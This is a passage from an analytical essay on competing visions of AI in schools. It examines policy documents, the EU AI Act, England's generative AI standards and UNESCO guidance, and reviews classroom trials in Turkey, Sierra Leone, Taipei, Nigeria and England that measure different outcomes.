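Federal policy has changed since then. THE Journal's *Department of Education Issues New Guidance on Education Technology and Screen Time* (2026) reports that Kirsten Baesler, an assistant secretary of education, sent schools a letter in August 2026 about the educational value of technology. Screen time had become a federal concern alongside competitiveness. Klein's *Trump Administration Scraps Biden-Era Guidance on AI Bias in Schools* (2026) reported on 3 December that the administration had withdrawn more than 100 education guidance documents, including one on AI bias. The withdrawal doesn't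 change civil rights law, but it leaves schools with less federal advice on how an AI system might treat some students unfairly.

Competition is a central theme outside the West too. In 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. The plan promoted "intelligent education", the use of AI throughout teaching and school management, and called for AI courses in primary and secondary schools. *Talking AI into Being* (Bareis and Katzenbach, 2022) compared the AI strategies of China, the United States, France and Germany. The Finnish researchers summarise its main finding as being that national strategies often present AI as inevitable and highly disruptive, and appeal to a grand legacy and international competition. Bareis and Katzenbach also found that the four governments described very different futures, though they gave similar reasons for having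 to act.

If schools accept that AI is inevitable, they can only choose how well to prepare for it, and a parent who asks whether children should use it at all seems to have missed the point. But policy documents are poor evidence that a technology is inevitable, because the people who write them are often trying to bring about the future they predict.

Governments used similar arguments long before modern AI. Lina Rahm's 2019 thesis, *Educational Imaginaries*, traces the history of Swedish popular education, a form of voluntary adult learning. She found that since the 1950s people had seen it as a way to solve the problems of computerisation and help society benefit from computers. Each new technology can prompt the same claim that citizens are not ready and need more education. The claim may still be right today, but its history gives schools a reason to ask which skills the new technology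 requires and how long those skills will remain useful.

### Access and rights

Other promoters start with the children whom schools fail. Bulathwela, Holloway and colleagues at University College London point out in *Could AI Democratise Education?* (2021) that hundreds of millions of children reach adulthood without basic skills. The researchers imagine a learning companion that would work across languages, cultures and disabilities and stay with a person for life. Teachers would have more time for personal attention, and learners could correct the system's assessment of what they know.

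Their proposal relies on free educational materials, with Wikipedia as a common index. Suppose a textbook in Kenya and a video in Brazil both teach photosynthesis. A program could link each to the same Wikipedia topics, work out what a learner needs to know first, and offer the video in translation to a student who has finished the textbook chapter. Local teachers could also change the materials, because the licences allow it.

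Bulathwela and colleagues worry that AI could instead widen the gap between rich and poor countries. Most of the teaching materials AI had helped collect were in widely used European languages, and developers often tested their systems in conditions unlike those in poorer schools. The paper argues for a research programme and does not test a companion with learners. It also repeats the two-sigma claim, so Bloom's number lends support to this vision too.

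In the foreword to UNESCO's *AI and the future of education* (2025), a collection of 21 essays, Stefania Giannini, who leads the UN agency's education work, describes a child in Ghana who practises algebra with a teacher and with an AI tutor on WhatsApp. Such a tutor could plausibly reach many children because it needs only a phone and a connection, but a third of humanity is still offline, according to the same volume. Its contributors also describe obstacles that a connection would not remove. Marloes Williams van Elswijk, for example, writes about deaf children in poorer countries. Many of them have had too little exposure to any language, and the data that developers use contains few examples of how they communicate. She wants developers to design systems with deaf communities and combine them with human support.

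UNESCO itself puts more weight on rights than on how many people AI can reach. In the introduction, it calls education a "relational, social, ethical and civic undertaking" and complains that commercially powerful organisations have too much influence over the debate. Giannini wants education "safeguarded as a public good". One contributor, Arafeh Karimi, calls for teachers and students to help design AI systems, auditors to check the effects on trust and well-being, and teachers to oversee the use of data. Schools could write such conditions into their purchasing contracts.

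People with very different plans, however, can use the term "human-centred". Andreas Horn, an executive at IBM, writes in the same volume that AI should give teachers the capacity "to do what only humans do". He recommends using AI selectively and setting public limits on it. But he also cites a forecast that nearly 60 percent of workers will need retraining by 2030, and wants AI literacy to rank with reading and mathematics. Abeba Birhane, who studies the accountability of AI systems, wants educators to resist wholesale adoption until there is independent oversight, regulation and a real say for teachers and families. A head teacher who consulted both would hear much the same values but could get opposite advice about whether to sign a contract this year.

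In the UNESCO volume, Markus Deimann and Robert Farrow describe six imaginaries in debates about higher education: personalised learning for everyone, the machine as perfect educator, technology as a cure for education's failings, a market free of government regulation, the surveillance state and ecological catastrophe. Their essay draws on earlier research but does not analyse a defined sample of texts, so it cannot show how common each imaginary is. Surveillance and catastrophe fit the list poorly because they are fears, while the list starts from Jasanoff's definition of imaginaries as desirable futures. Their most useful suggestion is to ask whose interests a vision serves. The idea of a classroom without a teacher, for example, suits a government that wants to cut costs and a company that wants to expand. The list has no separate entry for protecting childhood, which became a prominent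 aim in American schools the following year.

### Protecting childhood

In May 2026 the AFT's president, Randi Weingarten, called for schools to restrict AI. Less than a year earlier, the union had wanted a "seat at the table" with AI companies (Sparks, 2026). The AFT's *Devices-Down, Eyes-up, Hands-On Learning* sets out Weingarten's ten-point plan. Children would generally have no screens at school until third grade and no student-facing AI in elementary school. Older students could use AI only under a teacher's supervision. Weingarten also wanted to ban companion chatbots, which simulate human relationships, for children until at least age 16.

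This vision depends on the idea of productive struggle, the effort on a hard task that people believe causes learning and that a tool may remove. A child who spends ten minutes working out why a subtraction went wrong may learn more than one who gets the answer at once. Weingarten did not use the term, but gave "relationship-building and persistence" as reasons for keeping AI away from young children. In *‘Devices Down, Eyes Up, Hands-On’*, the AFT's account of the speech, the union also warned of "cognitive offloading", or letting a machine do one's thinking. Teachers would respond with projects, discussion and practical work.

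Weingarten supported the diagnosis with an analysis by the neuroscientist Jared Cooney Horvath, which found that American reading and mathematics scores were rising before states adopted educational technology on a large scale and then began to decline. She conceded that correlation is not causation. The analysis also covers educational technology in general, so it is weak evidence about how a chatbot affects a nine-year-old.

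In its plan, the union demands research on AI that is not funded by industry, which suggests that it is open to evidence on at least some points. It does not state what result would justify allowing AI in elementary schools. Mulgrew came closer to giving a condition, and his position fits the definition of skepticism used here rather than refusal. When he backed New York City's one-year ban on most student use, he wanted trained teachers to examine the materials before the city considered lifting the ban.

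The union has also written part of its vision into contracts. Sparks (2026), in *Microsoft Agrees to New Student Privacy Protections for AI*, describes a 30-page agreement that Microsoft signed with the academy in September 2026. Microsoft may not train AI models on student data, except specific safety-related data, and must report breaches within 72 hours. The agreement bans companion chatbots and gives schools control over new features. Microsoft may still use data on how people use its products to improve them, after removing identifying details. Sparks points out that AI can sometimes identify people by combining such data with other information.

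The AFT presented the agreement as a response to the lack of meaningful federal and state rules. The children's advocacy group Fairplay applauded the unions' efforts, according to Common Dreams' *As Congress Fails to Take Action on AI*. In November the AFT (2026) also announced a binding agreement with Anthropic. These contracts make the vision more durable than a speech could. They cover safety and privacy but cannot guarantee that a child will persist with a difficult problem.

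### Refusal

Some critics think schools should not use AI at all. In *An Uncomfortable Union*, Cherkin and Champney attacked Weingarten for working with OpenAI and wrote, "There isn't a way to use AI ethically". They object that companies built their models on plagiarised work and that the products benefit a few powerful firms instead of children. A trial showing higher test scores would not resolve either objection.

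The linguist Emily Bender makes a longer case in the UNESCO volume. She argues that language models process only the form of words and that readers supply the meaning, so any intelligence they perceive is a projection. A chatbot may also give each student different errors, and 30 separate misunderstandings are harder for a teacher to correct than one the whole class shares. Above all, she thinks teaching depends on relationships and on knowing particular students, which the words of a lesson do not capture. She also thinks users give something up even when a product is free, because the company gains data and a better reputation.

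Bender's description of language models as little more than a parlour trick has aged badly as they have become more capable, and her worry about errors weakens as they become more accurate. These improvements do not address her point about relationships. A school could accept that a chatbot explains fractions perfectly and still want each child to learn them from someone who knows that child. Bender's advice is less absolute than Cherkin and Champney's. She tells education leaders to answer "No, thank you" when they have no time to examine a product's costs thoroughly.

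Another argument for refusal, made by Madaio, Mayfield and colleagues (2021) in *Beyond "Fairness"*, is that a system can pass the usual test of fairness and still reinforce injustice. Researchers often test whether a system is equally accurate for different groups, such as rural and urban students. If software detected boredom from students' behaviour equally well in every group, that would not settle whether a school should monitor children's emotions, or whether bored students need a better curriculum. Madaio and colleagues use critical theory and Black feminist scholarship to examine several kinds of educational AI, and they include dismantling a system among the possible remedies. Their work is conceptual and does not measure how often such harm occurs. Two of the paper's four authors worked at Microsoft Research, so refusal has some support, or is at least discussed, inside the industry's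 own research laboratories.

### How the visions combine

The AFT has different visions of AI for teachers and for young children. It trains teachers to build AI agents but wants to keep chatbots away from young children. A teacher who already knows how to write can use AI to draft a worksheet without losing the skill that a child is still trying to acquire. The union also separates students by age, with protection in elementary school and supervised use later. Its plan adds "career-connected learning" in every grade, so it aims to prepare children for work even in grades where it wants to keep AI out.

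Trump's order combines visions differently. It prioritizes training that reduces teachers' administrative work and encourages AI tutoring, but both serve the larger aim of national leadership. It also calls for students to learn about AI "from the earliest stages". This appears to conflict directly with the union's plan, but part of the conflict disappears if schools separate learning about AI from using it. For example, a teacher could use only picture cards to explain to eight-year-olds how a computer learns to tell cats from dogs. The remaining dispute is whether early practice with AI tools gives children an advantage they could not easily gain at 14.

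Some promoters of these visions have more power than others. Eynon and Young (2021), in *Methodology, Legend, and Rhetoric*, interviewed 34 people from universities, industry and policy and analysed documents about AI in lifelong learning. They found that the three groups understood AI differently and that commercial practice had the most influence. Linderoth and Stenberg's 2025 essay presents two fictional stories about schools, which draw on common imaginaries and their earlier interviews with teachers. They emphasise the role of AI designers and the education technology industry, and argue that teachers should help decide what technology belongs in schools. The stories cannot show how much power companies have, but they can make the consequences of a design decision easier to discuss.

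The agreements of 2026 suggest that a large union can win back some of this influence, but companies can adapt to several visions at once. Microsoft helped fund the teachers' academy and accepted the unions' privacy rules. Sparks reports that in the same year the company was piloting classroom software that promised teachers "real-time visibility into student activity". A teacher who wants relief may welcome that feature because it shows which students need help, while a parent who wants to protect childhood may see it as a company monitoring children.

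## How does a vision become a standard for judging a tool?

A vision affects what schools buy only once somebody has turned it into a test that a tool can pass or fail. This usually takes five decisions: defining a problem, choosing an outcome, settling what to compare the tool with and for how long, adopting a way of measuring, and writing the test into a contract, a product standard or a law. People with a different vision could object to any of these decisions, but the later ones tend to look like technical details and attract less argument.

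### From a problem to a rule

A company that sells a chatbot to help 12-year-olds with their mathematics homework might say that pupils get stuck in the evening and have nobody to ask. Rahm and Rahm-Skågeby's work on problematisation concerns this first step, deciding what the problem is. Linderoth and Stenberg draw on it to point out that offering a technological "solution" to an educational "problem" presents education as somehow broken. How the problem is described then limits the remedies. A chatbot that is always available is an obvious answer if pupils lack help, but it may make things worse if they give up too easily.

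*The ex-machination of teacher education* (2026), a critique of the politics of AI, describes another diagnosis, that the teaching profession is out of date. A ministry that accepted this would naturally count how many teachers adopt AI. It might also attribute a teacher's reluctance to a lack of training when it was a judgement about the tool.

The problem a tool is meant to solve suggests which outcome to measure. If the problem is that pupils lack help, the company might count the exercises they complete. If the problem is that they give up too easily, a school would want to know how long they persist on their own.

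The next step is to choose a comparator, the alternative against which people measure the tool. This choice can reverse the verdict, as it did for the college students who learned more from tutoring software than from ordinary classes but less than from human tutors. The time span can reverse it too. Suppose pupils with the chatbot get 70 percent of their homework right and pupils without it get 60 percent. On a test three weeks later, which everyone takes without the chatbot, those who had used it get 56 percent and the others still get 60. The company can truthfully report the ten-point gain on homework, while a skeptical parent can just as truthfully report the four-point loss on the test.

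The way a school measures an outcome narrows it further. Persistence is hard to measure directly, so the school might record how many minutes pass before a pupil asks for a hint. This would count a pupil who spent those minutes looking out of the window as persistent.

Finally, someone writes the measure into a rule. A purchasing contract might require vendors to report how long each homework chatbot takes to give a first hint. Buyers can then apply the measure without sharing, or even knowing, the vision behind it.

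The measure can also come before the vision. The company may already record hint requests, and the school may adopt that figure because it is free, then justify the choice later by saying it cares about persistence.

The table shows the test each vision would lead to if its supporters applied it consistently. These tests are reconstructions, because few supporters have published full criteria.

| Vision | Purpose of the tool | Outcome measured | Comparator | Evidence accepted | Harm most likely to be missed |
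|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal tutor | Teach each child at an individual pace | Test scores | A human tutor in the promise, an ordinary class in most studies | Controlled trials | Weaker unaided performance, less learning with classmates |
| Relief for teachers | Reduce routine work | Hours saved | The same work without the tool | Time logs, staff surveys | Teachers know less about how their pupils think |
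| National competitiveness | Prepare a workforce skilled in AI | Students and teachers trained, tests of AI skills | Other countries | Enrolment figures, rankings | Lost time in other subjects, skills that soon go out of date |
| Wider access | Reach children with poor teaching or none | Children reached, basic skills | No teacher, or a very large class | Usage data, field trials | A cheap substitute that delays the hiring of teachers |
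| Human-centred education | Support rights and participation | Privacy, fairness, a say in decisions | Legal and ethical principles | Audits, impact assessments, consultations | A tool that respects rights but teaches little |
| Protected childhood | Preserve effort, attention and relationships | Unaided performance, persistence, well-being | Teaching without AI | Independent long-term studies | Children go without help they needed |
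| Refusal | None | How companies build AI and who profits | A school without AI | Evidence about the industry's conduct | Lost benefits for children with no other help |

If a teacher who has stopped marking essays knows less about how the class thinks, a time log won't show it, because it isn't designed to track that. The school would have to suspect the harm first and then look for it with a different measure.

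### What the EU AI Act requires

Most official rules on educational AI come closest to the human-centred vision, and the most powerful of them is the European Union's AI Act. The Act bans some uses of AI and imposes special duties on others that it classes as "high-risk". Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* reproduces the amended text, which lists four such uses in education:

- deciding who gets into a school or course, or assigning people to one
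- evaluating what students have learned
- assessing what level of education someone should receive
- watching for forbidden behaviour during tests

The company that provides a high-risk system has to manage its risks, document how it works, and make sure it is accurate, secure and open to human oversight. In education, the company generally assesses for itself whether the system meets these requirements. A program that marks final exams would have to mark them accurately, but the company would not have to show that anyone learned more because of it.

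These duties do not apply yet. They were due in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July delayed several key obligations, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The European Parliament's *AI Act*, a timeline updated in October, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the education uses. One reason for the delay is that, years after lawmakers chose the criteria, the technical standards for checking them are not ready. The European standards bodies were supposed to write these standards, which companies could follow to show compliance, but missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one standard for high-risk systems, on how providers manage quality.

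The European Commission also reads the law as leaving out most AI tutors. Its *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) distinguish summative assessment, which leads to a grade or qualification, from formative assessment, which gives feedback while a student is still learning. Only systems that contribute to a summative assessment count as high-risk under the heading of evaluating learning. This excludes intelligent tutoring systems that give feedback and programs that adjust the difficulty of exercises. But a learning assistant that writes a report at the end of each unit becomes high-risk if the teacher uses the report to decide grades.

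This distinction makes sense if the main danger is an unfair decision, since a wrong grade could close off a career while a wrong hint might waste five minutes of a child's time. But a year of bad teaching can also close off a career, and if that is the main danger, the distinction makes less sense. The draft also fits awkwardly with the Act, which covers the evaluation of learning outcomes "including when those outcomes are used to steer the learning process". A program that picks the next exercise based on a pupil's last answers seems to do that. The Commission may settle this in the final version.

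Educational benefit comes up in the Act only when the Commission considers adding a use to the high-risk list or removing one, and has to weigh the likely benefits of that kind of system. A company never has to prove that its own product has educational benefits.

The ban on emotion recognition in schools works differently, because it does not depend on evidence about whether a system works. It has applied since February 2025, according to the European Commission's official overview, *AI Act*. A school may not use a camera system that infers boredom from pupils' faces, even if a trial shows that the system raises test scores. The only exceptions are for medical and safety reasons. In its draft guidelines, the Commission calls such systems intrusive and doubts their scientific basis, since people express emotions differently across cultures and situations. Lawmakers did not exempt systems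 that prove accurate, which suggests that reliability was not their only objection.

### What the British standards require

England has addressed the interaction between pupil and chatbot in more detail, though not in law. In January 2025 the Department for Education published safety "expectations" for generative AI in schools, and a year later it renamed them "standards" (govdiff, 2026). The new name sounds stricter, and in *Schools*, a written answer to Parliament, the education minister Olivia Bailey (2026) called them safeguards that developers "must meet". But the document is guidance for companies that supply schools and colleges, and it mostly uses "should" and "we expect".

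The current version is the Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2026). The older sections cover topics such as harmful content, security, privacy and intellectual property. The update added four sections, on cognitive development, emotional and social development, mental health, and manipulation. These bring concerns about protecting childhood into official guidance for companies that sell AI to schools.

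The section on cognitive development turns the idea of productive struggle into instructions for designers. A student-facing product should start with a hint or a partial step, prompt the pupil to try something, and show a full solution only after a "genuine learner attempt". It should also record when pupils let the product do their thinking, for example by pasting in an answer or clicking to reveal the solution, and report the amount to teachers. Under the section on emotional development, companies should avoid phrases such as "I think", which might suggest that the product is a person, and set time limits that pupils cannot bypass.

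The Department for Education also wants suppliers to support any claims with "robust and transparent evidence" and show that the product achieves its stated purpose. They should publish a child-development impact plan with hypotheses, outcome measures and review dates, and have experts monitor how the tool affects learners. This comes close to a test of learning, but the Department does not require a controlled trial, name a comparator or say how large a benefit should be. A company could choose pupils' enjoyment as the outcome measure in its plan.

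The design rules are stricter than the evidence rules and rest on a plausible theory about how children learn, but a product could follow all of them and still teach badly. For example, a pupil might type random numbers into three boxes to reach the full solution. Unless the product can distinguish genuine attempts from guesses, it will record three attempts and no offloading. The school would still have to measure the pupil's unaided performance to find out whether they had learned anything.

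So far, companies have publicly assessed their own compliance. Teachmate (2026), which makes an AI platform for teachers, published a table showing how it meets each standard, and reported that its chief executive and chief technology officer had helped the Department develop the standards. In *How our AI tools exceed the DfE's latest safety standards*, Urquhart claims that Oak National Academy's lesson-planning tools go beyond what the standards require. Such statements are useful if they let schools check the details, but both organisations have an interest in being judged compliant.

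An outside auditor would also struggle with some of the standards' wording. The University of Oxford's *Call for Submissions* invites people to invent educational AI products and scenarios that illustrate the standards, as part of a project with the Department to explain what the wording means in practice. While the standards still need invented examples to explain them, two inspectors could reach different verdicts on the same tool.

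### What UNESCO's guidance can ask for

UNESCO's *Guidance for Generative AI in Education and Research* (2023) has no legal force. It urges governments to protect data privacy and set a minimum age for independent conversations with chatbots. It also encourages schools and universities to check that tools are ethical and suitable for teaching, but it sets no trial or threshold that a tool would have to pass.

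A ministry can turn the advice into law or ignore it, but until it does either, much of the checking falls to people in classrooms. Ross and colleagues cite the guidance to point out that generative AI may be wrong and does not explain its answers by default, so teachers and students have to scrutinise what it produces. They warn against "responsibilising" young people, which means making them answerable for risks they did not create and cannot control.

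Their own project also shows how a short list of principles can miss what matters to people in schools. Their study of "responsible AI" in British secondary education concentrated on explainability, fairness and privacy. In workshops at three schools, 22 young people wanted to protect hard work and trustworthiness, and to keep education out of the wider trade in personal data. Privacy covers the trade in data, but none of the three principles would lead a school to ask whether a tool makes pupils work less hard. The group was small, and the researchers acknowledge that holding the workshops in schools could have encouraged answers that fit what schools usually say.

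### Why privacy is easier to check than learning

Under all of these rules, a company can sell a tutoring program without testing whether children learn from it, but it cannot so easily avoid questions about data. In Britain, organisations must assess the risks before they process personal data in ways likely to endanger people's rights, and the Department for Education expects such an assessment for every generative AI product. Staff training has a similar emphasis. The Department for Education's *Safe use of generative AI in education module 3* (2025) lists the main risks as safeguarding, ethics, data and intellectual property. The list omits learning, although a module about safety would not necessarily cover it.

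Schools also have a practical reason to judge a tool by its data practices, which are easier to check than its effect on learning. Before signing a contract, a school can ask where the company stores data and whether it trains models on pupils' work. One competent lawyer can check the answers for every school in a district. Evidence of learning arrives months after the purchase and may not apply to another school or to the next version of the product.

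It also takes many pupils. In a simple trial that randomly assigns pupils to two equal groups, the number needed in each group is about 15.7 divided by the square of the effect size. This gives an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of that size at the usual level of statistical significance. For an effect of 0.37, the average for human tutoring, each group needs about 115 pupils. For an effect of 0.1, which is more than most educational programmes achieve, each group needs about 1,570. Assigning whole classes instead of individual pupils usually raises the number further. Most schools could not run a trial that large, so it makes sense for a government or a large group of schools to pay for it.

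Blame also matters. Parents can find out who approved the contract with a company that leaks pupils' records, but probably nobody will notice if a mediocre program leaves a year group slightly worse at algebra, and anyone who does will have other possible explanations.

### Do law and convenience explain the criteria better?

These reasons support a simpler account of where criteria come from, in which schools check what the law requires and what they can easily measure, and visions have no real influence. The AI Act offers some support for this. A draft of its passage on education, reproduced in *EU AI Act §§35–36 (pp.94–97), draft*, began with a vision of AI that helps people gain digital skills and critical thinking so that they can take part in the economy and democracy. But the high-risk rules do not require a provider to show that its system improves critical thinking. If the vision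 had determined the test, the rules ought to reflect it more.

The British standards are harder to explain this way. The Department for Education names relevant laws under each of the older headings, from filtering to governance, but none under the four it added in 2026. Legal duty cannot easily explain the rules against doing a pupil's thinking or pretending to be a friend. Ease of measurement certainly cannot, because emotional dependence is much harder to detect than a missing password.

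A vision of childhood is only one possible source of the new rules. The Department said it updated the standards because of changes to the Online Safety Act and "emerging risks from generative AI", and officials may simply have responded to evidence of harm. *Generative AI in Education* (2026), a presentation on how the standards developed, lists more expert interviews, another literature review and discussions with over 1,000 pupils between the two versions. But evidence alone does not show that giving a pupil a full answer is harmful. The pupil loses something only if the exercise was meant to teach them how to solve it, so the rule depends on a view of what schoolwork is for.

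Convenience seems to have influenced how companies check the new concerns more than which concerns were listed. The worry is that children will stop thinking for themselves, but products are supposed to count pasted answers, requests for solutions and minutes of use. Software can record these automatically, while measuring how well children work without help requires a separate test.

The people who write laws also have their own visions. Oldenburg and Papyshev describe a study by Bakiner of 302 responses to the draft AI Act, which found that different groups held conflicting imaginaries of AI and disagreed about how far law should guide technology. A head teacher who follows the Act is obeying a legal duty, but the legislators who wrote it had to choose between such views. However, if every law counts as an embedded vision, no law could be evidence against the theory. To count as the source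 of a rule, a vision would have to appear in the record before the rule did and predict it better than rival visions or explanations do. The Act's ban on emotion recognition, for example, clearly reflects a judgement about values, but it covers workplaces as well as schools, so it probably comes from a general concern about surveillance and power rather than a vision of education.

The child-development impact plans could provide a fairer test. Suppliers have to choose their own outcome measures for these plans, and the Department cites no law requiring particular ones. If suppliers choose what is convenient, most plans will cover logins, satisfaction and minutes of use. Companies that share the vision of a protected childhood would have to measure what pupils can do without the product, even though the results might embarrass them.

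## What do classroom trials measure, and would another standard change the verdict?

Most trials of generative AI in education measure test scores, usually within days of students using the tool, and a few measure teachers' time. Judging the same tool by another standard can reverse the verdict. The clearest example is a trial in Turkey where students with a plain chatbot did much better on practice problems than students with only their notes and textbook, but worse on the exam.

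### One Turkish trial, several verdicts

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment at a large high school in autumn 2023. Nearly 1,000 students in about 50 classes took part in four 90-minute sessions, which covered about 15 percent of the term's mathematics. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, and students worked on practice problems and then sat a closed-book exam with very similar problems and no AI. Both practice and exam counted towards their grades.

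The classes differed only in how they practised. Some had just their notes and textbook. Others also had a plain chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4, much like ChatGPT. A third group had a version with safeguards. For this version, teachers had written the solution and common mistakes for each problem, and the model was instructed to give hints but never the full answer. The table converts the estimates in the preprint, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, into marks out of 100.

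| How the class practised | Practice problems | Exam without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Plain chatbot | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Chatbot with safeguards | 64.5 | 31.7 |

The plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48 percent but lowered exam scores by 17 percent, a loss of 5.4 marks (an effect size of about −0.19). The safeguarded chatbot more than doubled practice scores but made almost no difference to exam scores. The margin of error for its exam result runs from about three marks below the textbook group to two marks above it, so the trial rules out both a large benefit and a large harm.

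Bastani and colleagues conclude that the plain chatbot did damage because students used it as a "crutch". In the message logs, most students just asked for the answer. The chatbot's mistakes seem a less likely cause. It was right only 51 percent of the time when the researchers asked it for an answer, but its errors of reasoning on a practice problem did not lead to extra losses on the matching exam problem.

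A company that counts correct exercises would rank the safeguarded chatbot first, the plain one second and the textbook last. A school that cares about unaided performance would reject the plain chatbot and have no obvious reason to pay for the safeguarded one, since students with the textbook did as well. If the school surveyed its students instead, it might well approve both, because those with the plain chatbot did not think they had learned less, and those with the safeguarded one wrongly believed they had done better on the exam. Someone who wants to help weaker students would find that both chatbots narrowed the gap between students during practice but not in the exam.

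Even people who agree to judge by the exam can disagree about the safeguarded chatbot. Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, said in Tech & Learning's *High school math students used a GPT-4 AI tutor* that he had expected it to beat the textbook. The lack of any difference in exam scores disappoints anyone hoping for a personal tutor, but it could reassure a parent who feared that AI would stop children thinking.

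The case for the practice score is that these students will probably have AI at work, so perhaps schools should care most about what they can do with it, which is roughly the national competitiveness vision. Bastani and colleagues reply that people need the underlying skill to catch AI's mistakes. That reply was strong against a chatbot that was wrong half the time, but current models rarely get school algebra wrong. A better objection is that the practice score barely measured what the students could do. If they were copying, it mostly measured how well GPT-4 could do algebra, and a newer model would raise it without anyone learning to work with AI.

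### The strongest trials of 2026

The 2026 trial most useful to a ministry deciding whether to put AI in ordinary lessons took place in Sierra Leone. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes an eight-week trial in 48 mathematics classes, with 1,763 students, at 12 junior secondary schools. Half the classes used Guided Learning, a mode of Google's Gemini chatbot that responds mainly with questions and hints, in half of their mathematics lessons. The other classes had their usual teaching. Students using Gemini shared a device in pairs, while teachers planned the lessons, wrote the opening prompts and led a discussion at the end.

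The Gemini classes scored 0.258 standard deviations higher on a test written and run by an outside organisation, Oxford MeasurEd. That would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. But the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.49, so the true effect could be negligible or very large. Google and Fab AI also express the gain as 1.2 to 1.7 years of extra learning. This conversion implies that students in poorer countries typically gain only about 0.15 to 0.22 standard deviations a year, so a respectable improvement sounds much larger when expressed in years.

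The trial seems to fit the vision of wider access because qualified teachers are scarce in Sierra Leone, but students who were already good at mathematics gained most. The effect grew by 0.195 for each standard deviation of prior attainment. At that rate, a student who started one standard deviation below average would gain about 0.06, and one who started the same distance above would gain about 0.45. A ministry that wanted to raise the average should be pleased with this result, but one that wanted to help children who had fallen behind should look for another approach or at least change the lessons. Google and Fab AI acknowledge the problem and say they want to reverse the pattern.

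The comparison also tests several changes at once. Teachers in both groups had the same training, but only the Gemini classes got devices, paired work and lessons built around them. Google and Fab AI themselves credit the teachers as much as the software. The AEA RCT Registry, where researchers record their plans for trials, lists 10 December 2025 as the end of data collection, five days after the last lessons, so nobody yet knows how much the students remembered by spring.

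A trial in Taipei lasted much longer and isolated a single feature. Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, studied high school students on a five-month Python programming course. Everyone had the same lessons and chatbot, which avoided giving answers until a student had made a real effort. Half the students got practice problems in a fixed order, from easy to hard. For the other half, a program chose the difficulty of each problem.

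The program estimates how much each student has mastered and how fast they are learning. It updates these estimates after every problem, using the number of serious attempts and the quality of the student's conversation with the chatbot. For example, asking what a line of code does suggests something different from asking for the answer three times. The program then simulates many possible sequences of problems and assigns the first problem from the sequence that should lead to the best performance.

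Students given the adaptive order scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a supervised written exam, taken without AI and marked by external graders. The trial shows that choosing what a student should try next can matter, in addition to answering the student's questions, which was also part of Skinner's case for his machines. Because both groups had the chatbot, the trial does not show whether it helped anyone.

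The students were unusually motivated, since passing earned them a certificate they could use in college applications. The analysis covers 770 of the 1,047 who enrolled, excluding dropouts and students the organisers flagged for cheating, among others. Dropout did not differ significantly between the groups. The partners were the Taipei City Government and two American bodies, one overseen by the State Department, and the course served the city's goals for digital literacy and bilingual education. This was a competitiveness project, but its organisers judged it by a test that someone worried about dependence on AI could also accept.

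### What goes into the headline number

In mid-2024, the World Bank tested a six-week after-school English programme with about 800 first-year senior secondary students in Edo State, Nigeria. Teachers guided the students through sessions with Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot that ran on GPT-4. According to ICTworks, the teachers suggested an opening prompt, helped with further ones and led a short reflection at the end. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, by De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, reports the result that people usually quote, a gain of 0.31 standard deviations.

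The test behind that number covered English, knowledge of AI and digital skills. Students who had spent six weeks with a chatbot had an obvious advantage on the last two. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) reports separate gains of 0.24 in English and 0.21 on the school's regular end-of-term exam. Both are still good results, and the exam result is more convincing because the programme's staff did not design the exam.

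Officials who want a workforce comfortable with AI could reasonably prefer the 0.31. World Bank staff had a different vision. Their paper, *From chalkboards to chatbots in Nigeria*, opens with Bloom and presents AI as a chance to reach "the ideal of one-to-one tutoring". However, the trial tested the whole programme, including the extra hours and the teachers, so its results don't show how much the chatbot contributed. A state with little money would also want a comparison with after-school English classes with teachers but no AI.

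In another trial, the AI advised human tutors while they worked with children. According to *Tutor CoPilot* (2024), students whose tutors had the tool were 4 percentage points more likely to master a lesson's topic. The researchers also roughly estimated that a full year with the tool would raise scores on a broad end-of-year test by 0.024 standard deviations. By the formula in the previous section, a simple trial would need about 27,000 students in each group to detect an effect that small.

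Whether the tool is worth having depends on which of these results a district looks at and on the price, which the researchers estimate at $20 per tutor a year. An effect of 0.024 would be a poor return on an expensive programme, but at that price it may still be a bargain. A district that wanted the tool to make its tutors better, and not just improve the sessions where they use it, would have to find out how well they teach once the suggestions stop.

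### Saving teachers' time

The Education Endowment Foundation, a charity that funds trials in English schools, chose a different outcome. It explained in Schools Week's *Can ChatGPT help tackle teacher workload* that it wanted to know whether teachers could save time "without negatively affecting quality". The trial covered 259 teachers in 68 secondary schools preparing science lessons for pupils aged 11 to 13. Half had ChatGPT and a guide to using it, and the others agreed to prepare without generative AI.

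NFER, the research organisation that ran the trial, found that the ChatGPT group spent 56.2 minutes a week on this preparation and the others 81.5 minutes, a saving of 25.3 minutes, or 31 percent. NFER's *ChatGPT for lesson planning and preparation* reports no evidence of a difference in the quality of the resources. The tool met the standard of the teacher-relief vision, even though it was ChatGPT 3.5, a free model that is now long out of date. Teachers said they typically put the time into other planning and teaching tasks, or worked less.

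The evaluation did not test what pupils learned. In *Efficient ≠ Good*, the educational psychologist Paul Kirschner objects that "saving teacher time isn't the same as improving student learning". He cites an experiment that did follow the students, reported in *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*. In it, Sungu, Lira and Duckworth gave some teachers in a chain of Turkish private schools an AI assistant for ten weeks. The experiment involved 193 teachers and more than 2,800 students, according to FutureEd's *When Teachers Rely on AI, Student Engagement Drops, Study Finds*. The teachers mostly used the assistant to produce lecture notes, assignments and exams.

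Average exam results did not change, so a district that looked only at them would have concluded that the assistant was harmless. But students' motivation fell by 0.11 standard deviations, and they rated their courses as less enjoyable, less interesting and less important. Among students of weaker teachers, both achievement and confidence declined.

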